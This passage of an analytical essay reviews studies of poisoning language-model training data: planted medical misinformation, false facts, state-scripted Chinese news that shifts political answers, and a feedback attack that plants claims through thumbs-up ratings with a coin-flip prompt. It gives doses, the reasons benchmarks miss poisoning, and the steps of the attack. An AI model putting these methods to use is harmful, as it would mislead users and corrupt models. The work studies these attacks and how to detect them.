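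In a training run of 104.7 billion tokens, 0.001% is about a million tokens, or 1,700 average-length articles. Zhang and colleagues used about the same dose in each comparison, in runs of about the same size. The results aren't comparable because Alber and colleagues counted harmful passages about a topic rather than changes between true and false answers. A clean model of this size also writes some harmful medical text. The increase in harmful passages therefore shows that a small dose can make medical advice worse despite a large body of accurate literature, but not that it can reverse a model's answer about a particular fact it had learned well.

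### Why the benchmarks didn't change

The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, so a developer relying on these scores wouldn't have noticed the problem. The choice of benchmarks explains much of this. Two tested general language ability by asking models to predict the last word of a story or choose the most sensible continuation of a scene. A third, PubMedQA, gives the model a research abstract and asks questions about it, so the model doesn't have to rely on medical knowledge from training.

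The other benchmarks did test medical knowledge, but over a wide range. MedMCQA, for example, covers more than 2,000 healthcare topics, so a model could give bad advice about the few topics the poisoner chose and still lose few points. Small models may also score so poorly on medical exams that their scores can't fall much further. And the benchmarks ask models to choose from a list of answers, whereas the harm appeared in text the models wrote freely.

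Churina and colleagues had a similar result with TruthfulQA, a benchmark that measures whether models repeat common falsehoods. Poisoning made no statistically significant difference to the score in six of eight comparisons, even though the models were giving wrong answers about basic facts such as the capital of France. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, did fall sharply. They attributed the drop to the poison, but a 3-billion-parameter model that they trained for the same time on unpoisoned text lost about as much as the poisoned ones. Prolonged training on narrow text is therefore a more likely cause than the falsehoods.

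A developer could catch a poisoned fact by asking the model about it, but would first need to know which fact to check. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends that developers and health systems test for planted misinformation and compare outputs with biomedical databases instead of relying mainly on benchmark scores to judge safety.

### Checking answers against a reference

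Alber and colleagues built a screen that does this kind of comparison. It uses a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a relation between two concepts, such as a medicine that treats a disease. GPT-4 extracts the medical claims from a model's output in this form, and the screen flags any claim with no match in the graph as possible misinformation. The graph contained 21,706 concepts and 416,302 relations, which other researchers had extracted automatically from PubMed.

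According to the review, the screen caught 91.9% of the harmful content and had an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of warnings that are correct, so these figures imply that about one warning in five was a false alarm.

The screen depends heavily on the quality of its reference graph. When the researchers tried a different medical database, the screen recognised only about 11% of the true, harmless relations, so it would have flagged almost everything. Negative statements were also a problem, because the graph mostly records what is true. Early in development, the software was likely to match a claim that a medicine does not treat a disease with an entry saying that it does, so the researchers added a step to detect negation. A true claim about a new treatment might also fail the check until someone updates the graph.

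Checkable facts have an advantage over opinions because a screen can compare a finished model's answers with a reference. It can flag a false claim about a medicine whether the claim came from a poisoner, an honest mistake in the training data or the model's own invention. A screen for printer recommendations could catch a false price or a missing feature, but no database contains an agreed answer to which printer is best. Screening doesn't make a false fact any harder to plant, though, and it protects users only if someone builds the reference and runs the check.

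### What protects a fact during training?

Slocum and colleagues' four grades of claim are the best evidence that having a right answer does little by itself to protect a question from poisoning. All the claims were false and checkable, but the plausible ones often became almost indistinguishable from the model's ordinary knowledge. Claims that conflicted with basic knowledge about the world held up worst. This fits the earlier argument that text about related facts can protect a fact without stating it.

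It is harder to tell whether the number of related facts matters more than the amount of text. Physics books often state the correct law of gravity, and many other facts about orbits, tides and falling objects depend on it. A false report about one golfer contradicts fewer news stories and hardly affects anything else. Two examples suggest that repetition alone is not enough to protect a fact. Recipes repeatedly give 350°F for cakes, but Qwen3-32B still chose 450°F. Paris must be one of the most frequently stated capitals in any training set, but one of Churina and colleagues' models answered Marseille after training on text in which only 10% of passages were false. Single answers are weak evidence, though, and neither group varied the amount of competing text separately from how much else a claim contradicted.

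The arithmetic question seems to be a counterexample. A false product of 5 and 6 conflicts with elementary mathematics, but the 7-billion-parameter model adopted it after only 100 steps. The results may differ because Churina and colleagues mostly asked for the fact itself, whereas Slocum and colleagues also asked models to apply, defend and criticise it. A conflict with a model's other knowledge may do less to stop it from giving a planted answer than to stop it from maintaining that answer under further questioning. If so, users who ask a single question and accept the reply are the least protected.

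Slocum and colleagues list as a limitation that they didn't test normative beliefs, which concern what is good or what people should do. Their experiments therefore don't show where a preference for one printer brand would fall on their scale. It would probably behave more like their plausible claims than their egregious ones, because it contradicts few other facts, unless a model already strongly favoured the rival. But many false facts would be just as easy to plant. Whether a printer company recalled one of its printers last month has a definite right answer, but if a language model's training data ends before then, nothing in it contradicts a made-up report of a recall.

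## How far can slanted text move a contested political judgement?

The Chinese government has a stake in how models answer questions such as "Is China an autocracy?", and it publishes in bulk. Waight and colleagues ran six studies on how news that the Chinese state scripts or selects gets into training data and how it affects a model's answers. They believe that this influence has so far been unintentional.

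### How much state text reaches the training data

The researchers took 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier work had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset built from web crawls, for documents that shared long runs of words with these articles. Two research assistants checked a sample of the pairs that barely met the threshold for a match. One judged that 86% were copied from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% were.

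About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, or 1.64%, matched state text. Among documents that name political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the name. Pages about soccer or the weather matched at about the overall rate. Most of the matched documents overlap only partly with state text, so the share of tokens is lower. However, the search covered only two kinds of state text.

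Only 12% of the matched pages came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect the other 88%.

Censorship also removes text that would compete with the official view, whereas a printer maker can't remove reviews of a rival's products. Deleting texts can have the same effect as adding a larger number. If 300 texts favour a state's answer and 300 favour another, then by the counting formula the state could raise its answer from 50% to 67% by publishing 300 more texts or deleting 150 of its critics'.

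OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the second study looked for traces of state text in their models' output. The researchers gave five models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web. Models mostly memorise text that appears many times in their training data, so this is good evidence that the data included state text, though it doesn't show how much.

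### One model, three kinds of Chinese text

The third study is the only one of the six that changes a model's training text and measures the result. Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, on three sets of Chinese text:

- news articles that the state had scripted
- unscripted articles on similar topics from the same group of newspapers, which the state also controls
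- web pages from CulturaX, excluding any that resembled the state text

The researchers trained each version of the model on up to 64,000 examples of up to 512 tokens each, or at most about 33 million tokens in all. They saved a copy after every 6,400 examples and gave each copy the same supervised fine-tuning on 6,706 general instructions, mostly in English, so that it could answer questions.

They then asked each copy 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with the base model's and chose the one more favourable to China. The base model had gone through SFT but had not been trained on any of the new text. GPT-4o would choose an unchanged copy's answer about half the time.

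After 6,400 scripted examples, or at most 3.3 million tokens, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two sets of text also made its answers more favourable, but by less. The table below summarises its answers, translated from Chinese, to two of the questions after all 64,000 examples.

| Model | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
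|---|---|---|
| Base model | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government | To a certain extent |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy | Yes, and the government severely punishes misconduct |
| Unscripted news | No, its system is a hybrid | Yes, but there are problems, and the government may influence results |
| Web pages | Yes, and the Communist Party leads the government | Yes, and China has a multi-party system |

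On the first question, training on scripted news changed the model's answer from a definite yes to a definite no. The results on the second question were less clear. The model trained on unscripted news was more critical of the elections than the base model, and the one trained on web pages made a claim that was misleading because no party may compete with the Communist Party for power. Unpoisoned models also change their political answers when a question is reworded, so two questions are weak evidence.

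The 80% figure covers all 144 questions, but it counts wins and doesn't measure how far the answers moved. A model would score about 80% if it reversed its view on 60% of the questions and stayed the same on the rest, or if it became very slightly warmer on 80% and slightly cooler on the others. As a check, the researchers had GPT-4o judge whether each answer, taken alone, reflected positively on China. Scripted news again produced the largest rise in positive answers.

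### What the two comparison corpora rule out

The researchers compared scripted news with Chinese web pages and unscripted news to test other explanations for its effect. People who write in Chinese may write more warmly about China than people who write in English, so any Chinese text might have the same effect. This is partly true, because the web pages also made the model more favourable. The researchers used unscripted news to test whether the effect comes from reading Chinese newspapers on political and economic subjects. Scripted news had a larger effect than either, so something about the scripted articles themselves must matter.

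The matching is rough, though. The researchers paired each scripted article with an unscripted one of similar length from the same year and topic category, and dropped the 12.7% of scripted articles they couldn't match. The categories are as wide as "local politics", so a scripted article about a Party congress might be paired with a report on a town's budget. Some of the gap between the two kinds of news could therefore come from how often the articles mention the national leadership rather than how they describe it.

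The web pages are also an imperfect control, because their authors wrote under censorship. The experiment can't separate ordinary patriotism from the indirect effects of state control, so the gap between scripted news and web pages may understate the state's total influence.

The model's answers to the same kinds of questions about five other countries, including the United States and Russia, changed much less, so the new text didn't just make the model more positive about governments in general.

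### A data void in one language

Before the experiment, Llama 2 had been trained on very little Chinese text, and almost certainly little or no state-scripted news. It had almost no Chinese-language training data about Chinese politics, so a few million new tokens may have made up a large part of the total.

But the model already had an answer, probably learned mainly from English text, so only Chinese text on the subject was scarce. If competing text protected an answer regardless of language, the English text should have made the Chinese answer hard to change, and it didn't.

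The new text had a smaller effect on the model's English answers. Among the other languages tested, answers in traditional Chinese and Japanese moved most, followed by Korean. The amount of token overlap with the simplified Chinese training text follows the same order. By contrast, the false claims that Slocum and colleagues planted in English carried over to other languages at full strength. Their model was much larger, and most of their claims had less opposing text in any language. English may also be a better language to plant text in, because models that learn mostly from English seem to process other languages partly through English.

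Commercial models have trained on far more Chinese than Llama 2 had, so the same 3.3 million tokens would make up a smaller share of their Chinese training text. Waight and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1 8B, but that model is still small. They also point out that they trained their models on the state text last, and text used late in training tends to have more influence. In their view, the experiment shows a plausible mechanism, and nobody outside the companies knows how closely it resembles commercial training.

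The English SFT probably helped preserve the slant. When the researchers translated the same instructions into Chinese, the scripted news had a smaller effect on the Chinese answers. The 80% figure therefore comes from conditions that favoured the state, because the later training was mostly in a different language from the questions.

### Asking commercial models in two languages

If state media influences commercial models, they should give more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. To test this, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages and translated the answers so that each pair was in one language. Nine research assistants, who didn't know which answer was originally in Chinese, then chose the one more favourable to the government or leader in question. They chose the answer originally given in Chinese 75.3% of the time for questions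 about China and 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance, for questions about other countries.

The researchers then used language models as judges to test more systems. The answer given in Chinese was more favourable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. The difference between languages was no smaller in the larger models. All four models date from 2024 or earlier.

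The fifth study got similar results when it replaced the researchers' questions with 952 questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. In a sample of Chinese-language conversations about Chinese politics, about half of the users wanted ChatGPT to write something, often a school essay or a work document, and only about 30% wanted an answer to a question. A slanted judgement may therefore reach people who never asked the model for one.

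These audits show a difference between languages but can't show that scripted news caused it. Ordinary Chinese writing would produce some of the same difference, as the web pages did in the training experiment. The researchers also compared GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company developed under Chinese regulation. DeepSeek-R1 gave the more favourable answer about China on 99% of the questions. The rules a developer must follow may matter more than the news in a model's training data, but the comparison doesn't separate the two.

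### Thirty-seven countries

The last study looked for the same pattern outside China. The researchers chose 37 countries, such as Turkmenistan, Hungary and Norway, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main official language. They asked four commercial models about each country's government in that language and in English, and compared the results with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

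In countries with a less free press, the models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, the answers differed little or were less favourable in the local language. The pattern generally disappeared when the researchers asked about the United States in the same languages, so the cause isn't that some languages sound more polite about every government.

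But press freedom also correlates with many other things, including a country's wealth and how much has been written in its language. Waight and colleagues call this result correlational and say that none of their six studies is decisive alone. They argue that state control of the media best explains all six together. I think that is reasonable for China, where they have the matching text and the training experiment, but for the other 36 or so languages they have only the audit.

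Waight and colleagues ran most of their audits between late 2023 and early 2025. On the project's website, they repeated the memorisation test and the comparisons between Chinese and English and between countries on models that were current when the article appeared, but they didn't repeat the training experiment. The newer models completed the state-media phrases much more often than the older ones. All of them still gave more pro-government answers about China in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89.

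### Stronger or weaker, or the opposite answer?

A model's answers can differ between languages without being opposite. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, had GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate their agreement with 20 statements about the war in Ukraine, half pro-Russian and half pro-Ukrainian, in 112 languages. He subtracted average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the pro-Russian ones, giving a scale from −100 (fully pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (fully pro-Russian).

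The models' answers favoured Ukraine in every language, scoring −70.5 in Ukrainian, −53.9 in Swedish, −45.0 in Russian and −42.7 in Mandarin Chinese. Although the Russian state controls most large Russian-language news outlets, asking in Russian weakened the models' position without reversing it. Countries whose languages had more pro-Russian scores tended to have more favourable public opinion of Russia (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries) and to give less aid to Ukraine relative to the size of their economies (−0.71 across 41).

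The most pro-Russian score, −27.3, was in Sango, which is spoken in the Central African Republic. Russia has military ties with that country, but the score may have a simpler explanation. Models probably process Sango poorly, and a model that can't interpret a statement reliably might rate it near the middle, which would move its score towards zero. Chupilkin didn't trace any of the differences to training text.

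It would still be easiest for a government to supply much of the text in a small language. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted pages from state media sites in FineWeb, a large open collection of web text for training language models. State media supplied 17.8% of the pages in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian, but 1.0% in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese. The Chinese figure is far below Waight and colleagues' 1.64% partly because counting pages by site misses copies of state media text on other sites.

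A high share of state media doesn't show which way the text leans. State media makes up 7.7% of the Norwegian Nynorsk pages, and all of it comes from outlets with editorial independence. Li and colleagues class the American-funded Radio Free Asia as state-controlled, alongside China's Xinhua, and the two would describe Xinjiang very differently.

State media made up only 0.19% of English-language web pages in 2025, but the share of it that comes from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. These figures use the 2025 labels for every year, but the 2022 labels give a similar rise, from 33% to 82%. The researchers attribute the sharp rise after 2024 to independent outlets blocking web crawlers. Publishers who withhold their work from AI companies may therefore unintentionally remove text that competes with controlled outlets.

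### Political text on both sides

A poisoner who wanted to change a model's broad political outlook in English would have to outweigh a very large amount of existing text. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three open model families and used language models to classify documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 6.28 times as common as right-leaning ones, depending on the dataset.

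In the main pretraining data of OLMo 3, 3.84% of the documents leaned left and 2.17% leaned right. To even the balance, someone would have to add right-leaning documents equal to 1.67% of the whole collection, or about 17 million for every billion documents. This crude estimate treats all political text as one question. A narrower judgement, such as whether a particular minister did a good job, might have only a few hundred documents on either side.

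The researchers also compared the positions in each dataset with those of the model trained on it, across eight policy areas such as migration and welfare, and found an average correlation of 0.88. The correlation was already high in the OLMo 3 model before post-training, which suggests that pretraining text matters for political positions. But the four pretraining datasets closely resemble each other, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model would probably match a dataset it had never seen almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues describe their result as an association and don't claim that changing the data would change the models proportionally.

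### When one slanted topic affects others

The counting formula treats each question separately, but political views on different topics tend to go together. In a 2024 study, Chen and colleagues trained models on instructions and replies with an ideological slant. According to Li and colleagues' summary, even small amounts of this text shifted the models' positions, and the shift extended to other topics. A writer who favours one party's view on guns usually favours its view on taxes too, so a model that has learned this pattern might change its answers on both after training on slanted text about guns alone.

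Other attempts to steer models by fine-tuning have had smaller effects. According to Ceron and colleagues, several studies made models slightly less left-leaning, and one found that steering a model in one language also changed its political answers in others.

If this kind of spread also happens in pretraining, the number of tokens per claim understates a political poisoner's influence, because text about one issue would also affect answers about issues it doesn't mention. The poison would also be easier to notice than a printer maker's planted praise, which changes answers about printers, because testers could find a slant on immigration in answers about taxation and foreign policy too. But Chen and colleagues' text was fine-tuning data, which outsiders can rarely access.

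### Slant without a false sentence

Scripted news can change a judgement even when every sentence is true. A newspaper can report that a congress met, a railway opened and a corrupt official went to prison, and never mention the arrest of a dissident. A model trained on thousands of such articles would learn which words usually appear with the government, and those associations would affect its answer when someone asks whether the government is good.

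Slanted text can also shift a judgement through the definition of a word. The model trained on scripted news answered that China was not an autocracy and that its socialist system "fully reflects people's democracy". That answer uses "democracy" as the Chinese state does. Someone who thinks that democracy requires competitive elections will reject it. A reference database like the one behind Alber and colleagues' medical screen could settle the matter only if its makers had already taken a side.

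However, Waight and colleagues didn't check whether the scripted articles were accurate, so their experiment doesn't separate the effect of slant from the effect of falsehood. The model's answer about local elections calls them "fair", which is partly a matter of judgement, but it also says the government severely punishes electoral misconduct, which court records and election reports could help to check.

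### No matching test on facts

This evidence doesn't show that political opinions are easier to move than facts, because the training experiment asked only about political judgements. Its result also can't be compared directly with the experiments on false facts, because the training texts differed. Slocum and colleagues found that most of their false claims began to take hold after about 1 to 5 million tokens of text promoting only that claim. Waight and colleagues' model changed after at most 3.3 million tokens, and that text shifted answers to 144 questions even though it covered business, local government and many other subjects.

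These results don't establish that opinions need much less text per question, because the studies used different models and languages. Slocum and colleagues planted English text in a 70-billion-parameter model whose strongest language was English, whereas Waight and colleagues used a 13-billion-parameter model trained on little Chinese. The tests also had different thresholds for success. A slightly more favourable answer about the National People's Congress counted as a success, but a slight increase in the probability of a false law of gravity wouldn't have been enough for the model to state it.

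A fair test would train one copy of the model on false but checkable claims and another on slanted judgements, using the same amount of Chinese text in the same newspaper style and questions with similar starting margins. The experiment's design allows this, and it would take little more than the training runs that the researchers already did.

A side study of public health messages about vaccine schedules in more than 59 countries came closest to testing checkable facts, since official schedules are on record. The results suggest that health authorities also influence models' answers, particularly in languages that few people speak outside one country. But the study audited finished models, so it can't show whether answers about schedules were easier or harder to change than judgements about a government.

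## Does later training protect facts better than opinions?

Waight and colleagues trained their model on scripted news, then gave it only general instruction training, which didn't check its answers about China. The common claim assumes stricter post-training that rewards true answers, which would repair poisoned facts but not poisoned opinions. None of the poisoning experiments described above included such training on the planted questions, so the evidence for this part of the claim comes from how the methods work and from studies of unpoisoned models.

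### Correcting a planted falsehood

To reward truth, developers need questions with known answers. The model replies, a grader (often another language model) compares the reply with the reference answer, and reinforcement learning makes correct replies more common. If planted text had taught a model that Texas is smaller than California, asking it which state is larger would expose the error.

However, this correction gets weaker as the poison takes hold, because reinforcement learning can reward only the replies that a model actually writes. Suppose a developer collects eight replies to each question. If the model still gives the true answer 5% of the time, there is a 34% chance that at least one of the eight is true. If planted text has cut the true answer to 0.1%, the chance is only 0.8%. With two possible answers, the average push on the margin is proportional to

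p × (1 − p)

where p is the probability of the true answer. That is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.001 when p is 0.1%, so the push is about 250 times weaker. SFT avoids this problem because the developer supplies the true answer, which pushes at almost full strength when the model has nearly stopped giving it.

Both methods directly correct answers only to the questions that someone thought to include. A list of test questions might well cover the capital of France, but probably not the founding year of a small company, which is much easier to poison.

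Training a model to admit uncertainty could protect some facts that aren't on the list. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and "I don't know" earns nothing. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − 3(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if p is more than 75%. A model that learned this rule would decline to answer whenever its best answer had a probability below 75%. A planted falsehood would therefore need to be at least three times as probable as the truth before the model stated it (a margin of 1.1, the natural logarithm of 3), whereas without the rule it would only need to be more probable than the truth.

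This adds only modest protection against a falsehood that starts 7 behind. The rule would also help a poisoner who only wants to create doubt, because the model would stop giving the true answer once that answer's probability fell below 75%.

### What post-training leaves in place

Post-training might protect facts more broadly if it changed what a model has stored, not just its answers to particular questions. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes by comparing open models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, before and after post-training.

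They used pairs of statements that differ only in their subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They ran the true statement through the model and recorded the numbers it computed at each layer and token. They then ran the false statement, replacing its numbers with those from the true one at one layer and token at a time. If a replacement moved the model's answer from "false" towards "true", that location probably held part of the fact. They measured the answer as a margin, the log-probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE".

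The important locations were almost the same before and after post-training. On seven sets of statements, maps of these locations in the base Llama model and its post-trained version had correlations of 0.98 to 0.998. Du and colleagues set the weaker effects to zero before comparing the maps, which may have raised the correlations. They got the same result with facts taken from the fine-tuning data.

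Training could overwrite a fact without changing where it is stored. To test whether the stored information still worked, the researchers copied numbers from the original model into the post-trained one. This almost always had the expected effect, while copying in the other direction often failed. Post-training therefore seems to add new representations of facts while leaving the old ones usable.

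The researchers also found a direction in each model's internal numbers that separates true statements from false ones. This direction was very similar before and after post-training, but the direction associated with refusing harmful requests changed. This suggests that post-training has more effect on when a model refuses to answer than on what it treats as true, at least in these small models.

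Slocum and colleagues' probes mostly classed their planted claims as true, apart from the egregious ones. If post-training teaches a model to say what its weights already treat as true, it could therefore make the model repeat a planted falsehood more reliably. This is an inference from two separate studies, because Du and colleagues didn't poison their models.

The findings also point to a problem with training models to admit uncertainty. The 75% rule works only if a model's probabilities match how often it is right, and Du and colleagues cite earlier research that found post-trained models overconfident compared with the same models before post-training. Planted text would also make the model more confident in the falsehood.

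Written rules have the same problem. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, in August 2026 the company updated its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, to clarify how they should handle false or unsupported premises. If a user asks why Texas is smaller than California, a model can follow such a rule only if it still treats the premise as false.

### When there is no answer to mark

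If a user asks which printer vendor is best and the model answers HP, a grader can check only the supporting claims, such as the price of ink. Those claims can all be true even if the recommendation was poisoned.

People or other models still judge these replies, and the judges' preferences can affect training. Parikh suspects this happened when DPO changed which brands models picked.

Giving the judge written rules doesn't fully solve this. OpenAI asked people to rank four replies to each prompt by their own preferences, and built a model to rank the same replies by the Model Spec. It warned that this model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. The Model Spec also leaves many cases open, so the judge has to rely on something besides the rules to decide them.

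Post-training can therefore change an opinion by accident, and the change could as easily help a poisoner as hinder one. It could erase a planted preference for HP printers if the judge model happens to rate Epson higher, or strengthen that preference if the judge's pretraining data contained the same planted text.

### Balance as a target

Contested political questions also lack agreed answers, but developers have given their models a different target for them, balance. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that users can override only with explicit instructions. OpenAI also commits never to intentionally compromise objectivity through its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT. The Model Spec describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI says its models don't yet fully match it.

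OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes how the company tests for balance. It wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, asking about each topic from five political angles, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5, in its reasoning mode, then scored the replies on five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
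- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when there are several legitimate views
- refusing to discuss the subject without a good reason

OpenAI also wrote reference replies for this test, but they are examples of balanced writing, not correct verdicts. Even these replies scored above 0, the best possible score on a scale from 0 to 1. The older models GPT-4o and o3 had worst-case scores of 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. But the grader was also a GPT-5 model, so it may have favoured their style.

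OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in real use showed signs of political bias. It attributes this partly to how rarely people ask politically slanted questions. If 1% of conversations were political, up to one political reply in 100 could be biased under this estimate.

According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the company uses reinforcement learning to reward replies that match a list of written character traits. One trait is answering in a way that doesn't identify the model as conservative or liberal. Anthropic also gives the model similar instructions at the start of each conversation in its own app, and says these can make a substantial difference.

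For the test, Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests for help on 150 topics, with the two requests in each pair written from opposing political perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the two replies were equally helpful, detailed and well supported. A model that wrote three paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. This method needs no reference answer because the grader compares the replies with each other.

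Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic ran some models with their usual instructions and others, including GPT-5 and Gemini, without any, so small differences mean little. The choice of grader had a limited effect, as GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 92% of the time when it graded a sample of the same replies. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time.

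### Would balance stop a poisoner?

If balance training works as intended, a chatbot whose training data included slanted text might describe both sides and decline to give a verdict. Users would then see less of the slant, but the model's preference might remain and reappear when someone demanded a one-word answer. Neither evaluation tests whether this happens.

Changing the tone of an answer seems easy. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two coauthors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in models' answers on contentious topics. When prompted to be more neutral, many of the models gave answers that more users trusted. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so a neutral answer is weak evidence that the model has lost its preference.

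Both evaluations also focus on American politics. OpenAI started with American English and reports early signs that the same kinds of bias appear in other regions, while Anthropic says it did not assess international politics. Either test could miss a slant like the one Waight and colleagues found, which was stronger in Chinese than in English. A broad average could also hide a planted judgement about one government minister, just as medical benchmarks can miss bad advice about a few medicines.

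Training a model to be balanced might even help someone spread a false fact. Anthropic asks Claude to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. If planted text makes a settled medical question look disputed, a model trained this way might present the falsehood as one of two reasonable views. Anthropic also asks for factual accuracy, which should prevent this, but only if the model can still distinguish settled questions from disputed ones.

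Political balance and truthfulness can also conflict during training. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) tested reward models, which supply the scores for reinforcement learning. The models were trained on datasets of true and false statements, with explicitly political content removed, and then scored matched left-leaning and right-leaning political statements. The left-leaning statements got higher average scores in 11 of 12 cases.

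This older evidence is about the scores that reward models give and doesn't show how much a finished chatbot's answers would shift. Several of the 12 cases also used the same datasets, so they aren't independent. The lean may have come partly from pretraining, since Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3's political positions already matched its data before post-training. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that developers can train a model on facts without affecting its opinions.

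### Rules about recommendations

OpenAI and Anthropic's published rules on commercial recommendations mainly concern the companies' own incentives. In September 2025, OpenAI added a "No other objectives" section to its Model Spec, committing the company to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue. OpenAI also said, when it introduced its advertising principles, that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, and it repeated this in *Testing ads in ChatGPT*.

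Anthropic has promised not to show ads. Vice's *Anthropic says Claude stays ad free* quotes a February 2026 post in which the company says advertisers won't influence Claude's replies and the replies won't include product placements users didn't ask for. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* gives as one reason that users may be unable to tell whether a recommendation has a commercial motive.

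Planted praise creates the same problem for users without breaking any of these rules. A company can keep its advertising business separate from its models and still train them on a printer maker's fake reviews. MediaPost, which covers the advertising industry, asked in its report on OpenAI's political evaluation how the company could prevent brand bias if the reviews in its training data were biased.

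Neither company appears to publish a test of brand recommendations comparable to its political evaluation. OpenAI has released test scenarios meant to cover as much of the Model Spec as possible. Some of them may involve commercial cases, but a few scenarios couldn't cover thousands of product categories.

A tester could adapt Anthropic's paired method for brands by asking a model for the best case for HP over Epson, then for Epson over HP, and comparing the replies. A large difference might come from a planted preference, or just from one company making better printers.

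Training a model to give balanced answers is also less useful for shopping than for politics. Someone who asks about abortion may want several perspectives, but someone who asks which printer to buy usually wants a recommendation. A developer could train the model to refuse to recommend a product, which would stop a poisoner from controlling the choice but also make the model less useful.

### User feedback as a way in

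Post-training can also introduce falsehoods. Some developers train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) tested in *LLM Hypnosis* whether a user could plant facts through these ratings, without being able to write the replies or edit the training data.

The attacker tells the model to flip a coin and give an ordinary reply for one side and a reply containing the planted claim for the other. The attacker then rates the planted reply positively when it appears, or rates the ordinary one negatively. When the developer later trains on these ratings, the model becomes more likely to produce the planted claim, even for users who never mention a coin.

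The instruction makes the two replies about equally likely, whatever the model would normally say, so the attacker doesn't need to find a question on which the model is already undecided. Hilel and colleagues designed it this way because near-even odds give training a stronger signal. When someone asks about the subject normally, the planted claim still has to overcome the model's usual preference.

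The researchers tested this on Zephyr-7B-beta, an open 7-billion-parameter model, with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from individual replies marked as good or bad. In the first experiments, they planted claims about two invented things, such as that a "wag" is a jungle animal. Poisoned ratings made up 10% of the 2,000 training examples. They asked the model multiple-choice questions and counted how often it gave the planted claim a higher probability than the unpoisoned alternative.

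| Access and method | Questions on which the model preferred the planted claim |
|---|---|
| Before the attack | 5% |
| Coin-flip prompt alone | 51% |
| Coin-flip prompt followed by an ordinary question about the subject | 65% |
| Attacker writes the training replies directly | 97% |

The model's score on a short general-knowledge test barely changed, so this test wouldn't have alerted a developer.

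The researchers also planted fake financial news, including a claim that Apple had cancelled production of the iPhone 17. With 2,000 ordinary ratings in the training data, 1,000 poisoned ones raised the model's preference for the false headlines from about 27% to 85%. With 10,000 ordinary ratings, the same 1,000 poisoned ones raised it from 32% to 73%. As the poisoned share fell from a third to about 9%, the increase fell from 58 points to 41.

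These ordinary ratings were about unrelated subjects, so they didn't contradict the false headlines, and they came from a dataset the researchers chose that Zephyr had already trained on. Ratings from users who corrected the headlines might have protected the model more. A commercial developer would also have far more ratings and could filter out repeated requests to flip a coin.

The planted facts were also easy targets, because the model had seen no text about their subjects. The researchers had invented the animal, and Zephyr dates from 2023, so it had no news about the iPhone 17. The experiment therefore doesn't show that user ratings could make a model deny that Everest is taller than Mont Blanc.

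It does show that post-training can leave checkable facts no better protected than opinions. A thumbs-up records that a user liked a reply, and nobody checks it against a reference unless the developer adds that step. The same kind of data can also shift opinions. Hilel and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers used a small number of planted examples to make models more positive about chosen subjects, although those attackers could write both the requests and the replies.

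### What ordinary fine-tuning removes

The experiments on planted comparisons don't support the idea that later training repairs facts but leaves planted opinions in place. In Graf and colleagues' larger models, SFT removed most of the planted brand preference even though no truthfulness objective targeted it. In Zhang and colleagues' models, shifts on both products and facts persisted after SFT and DPO.

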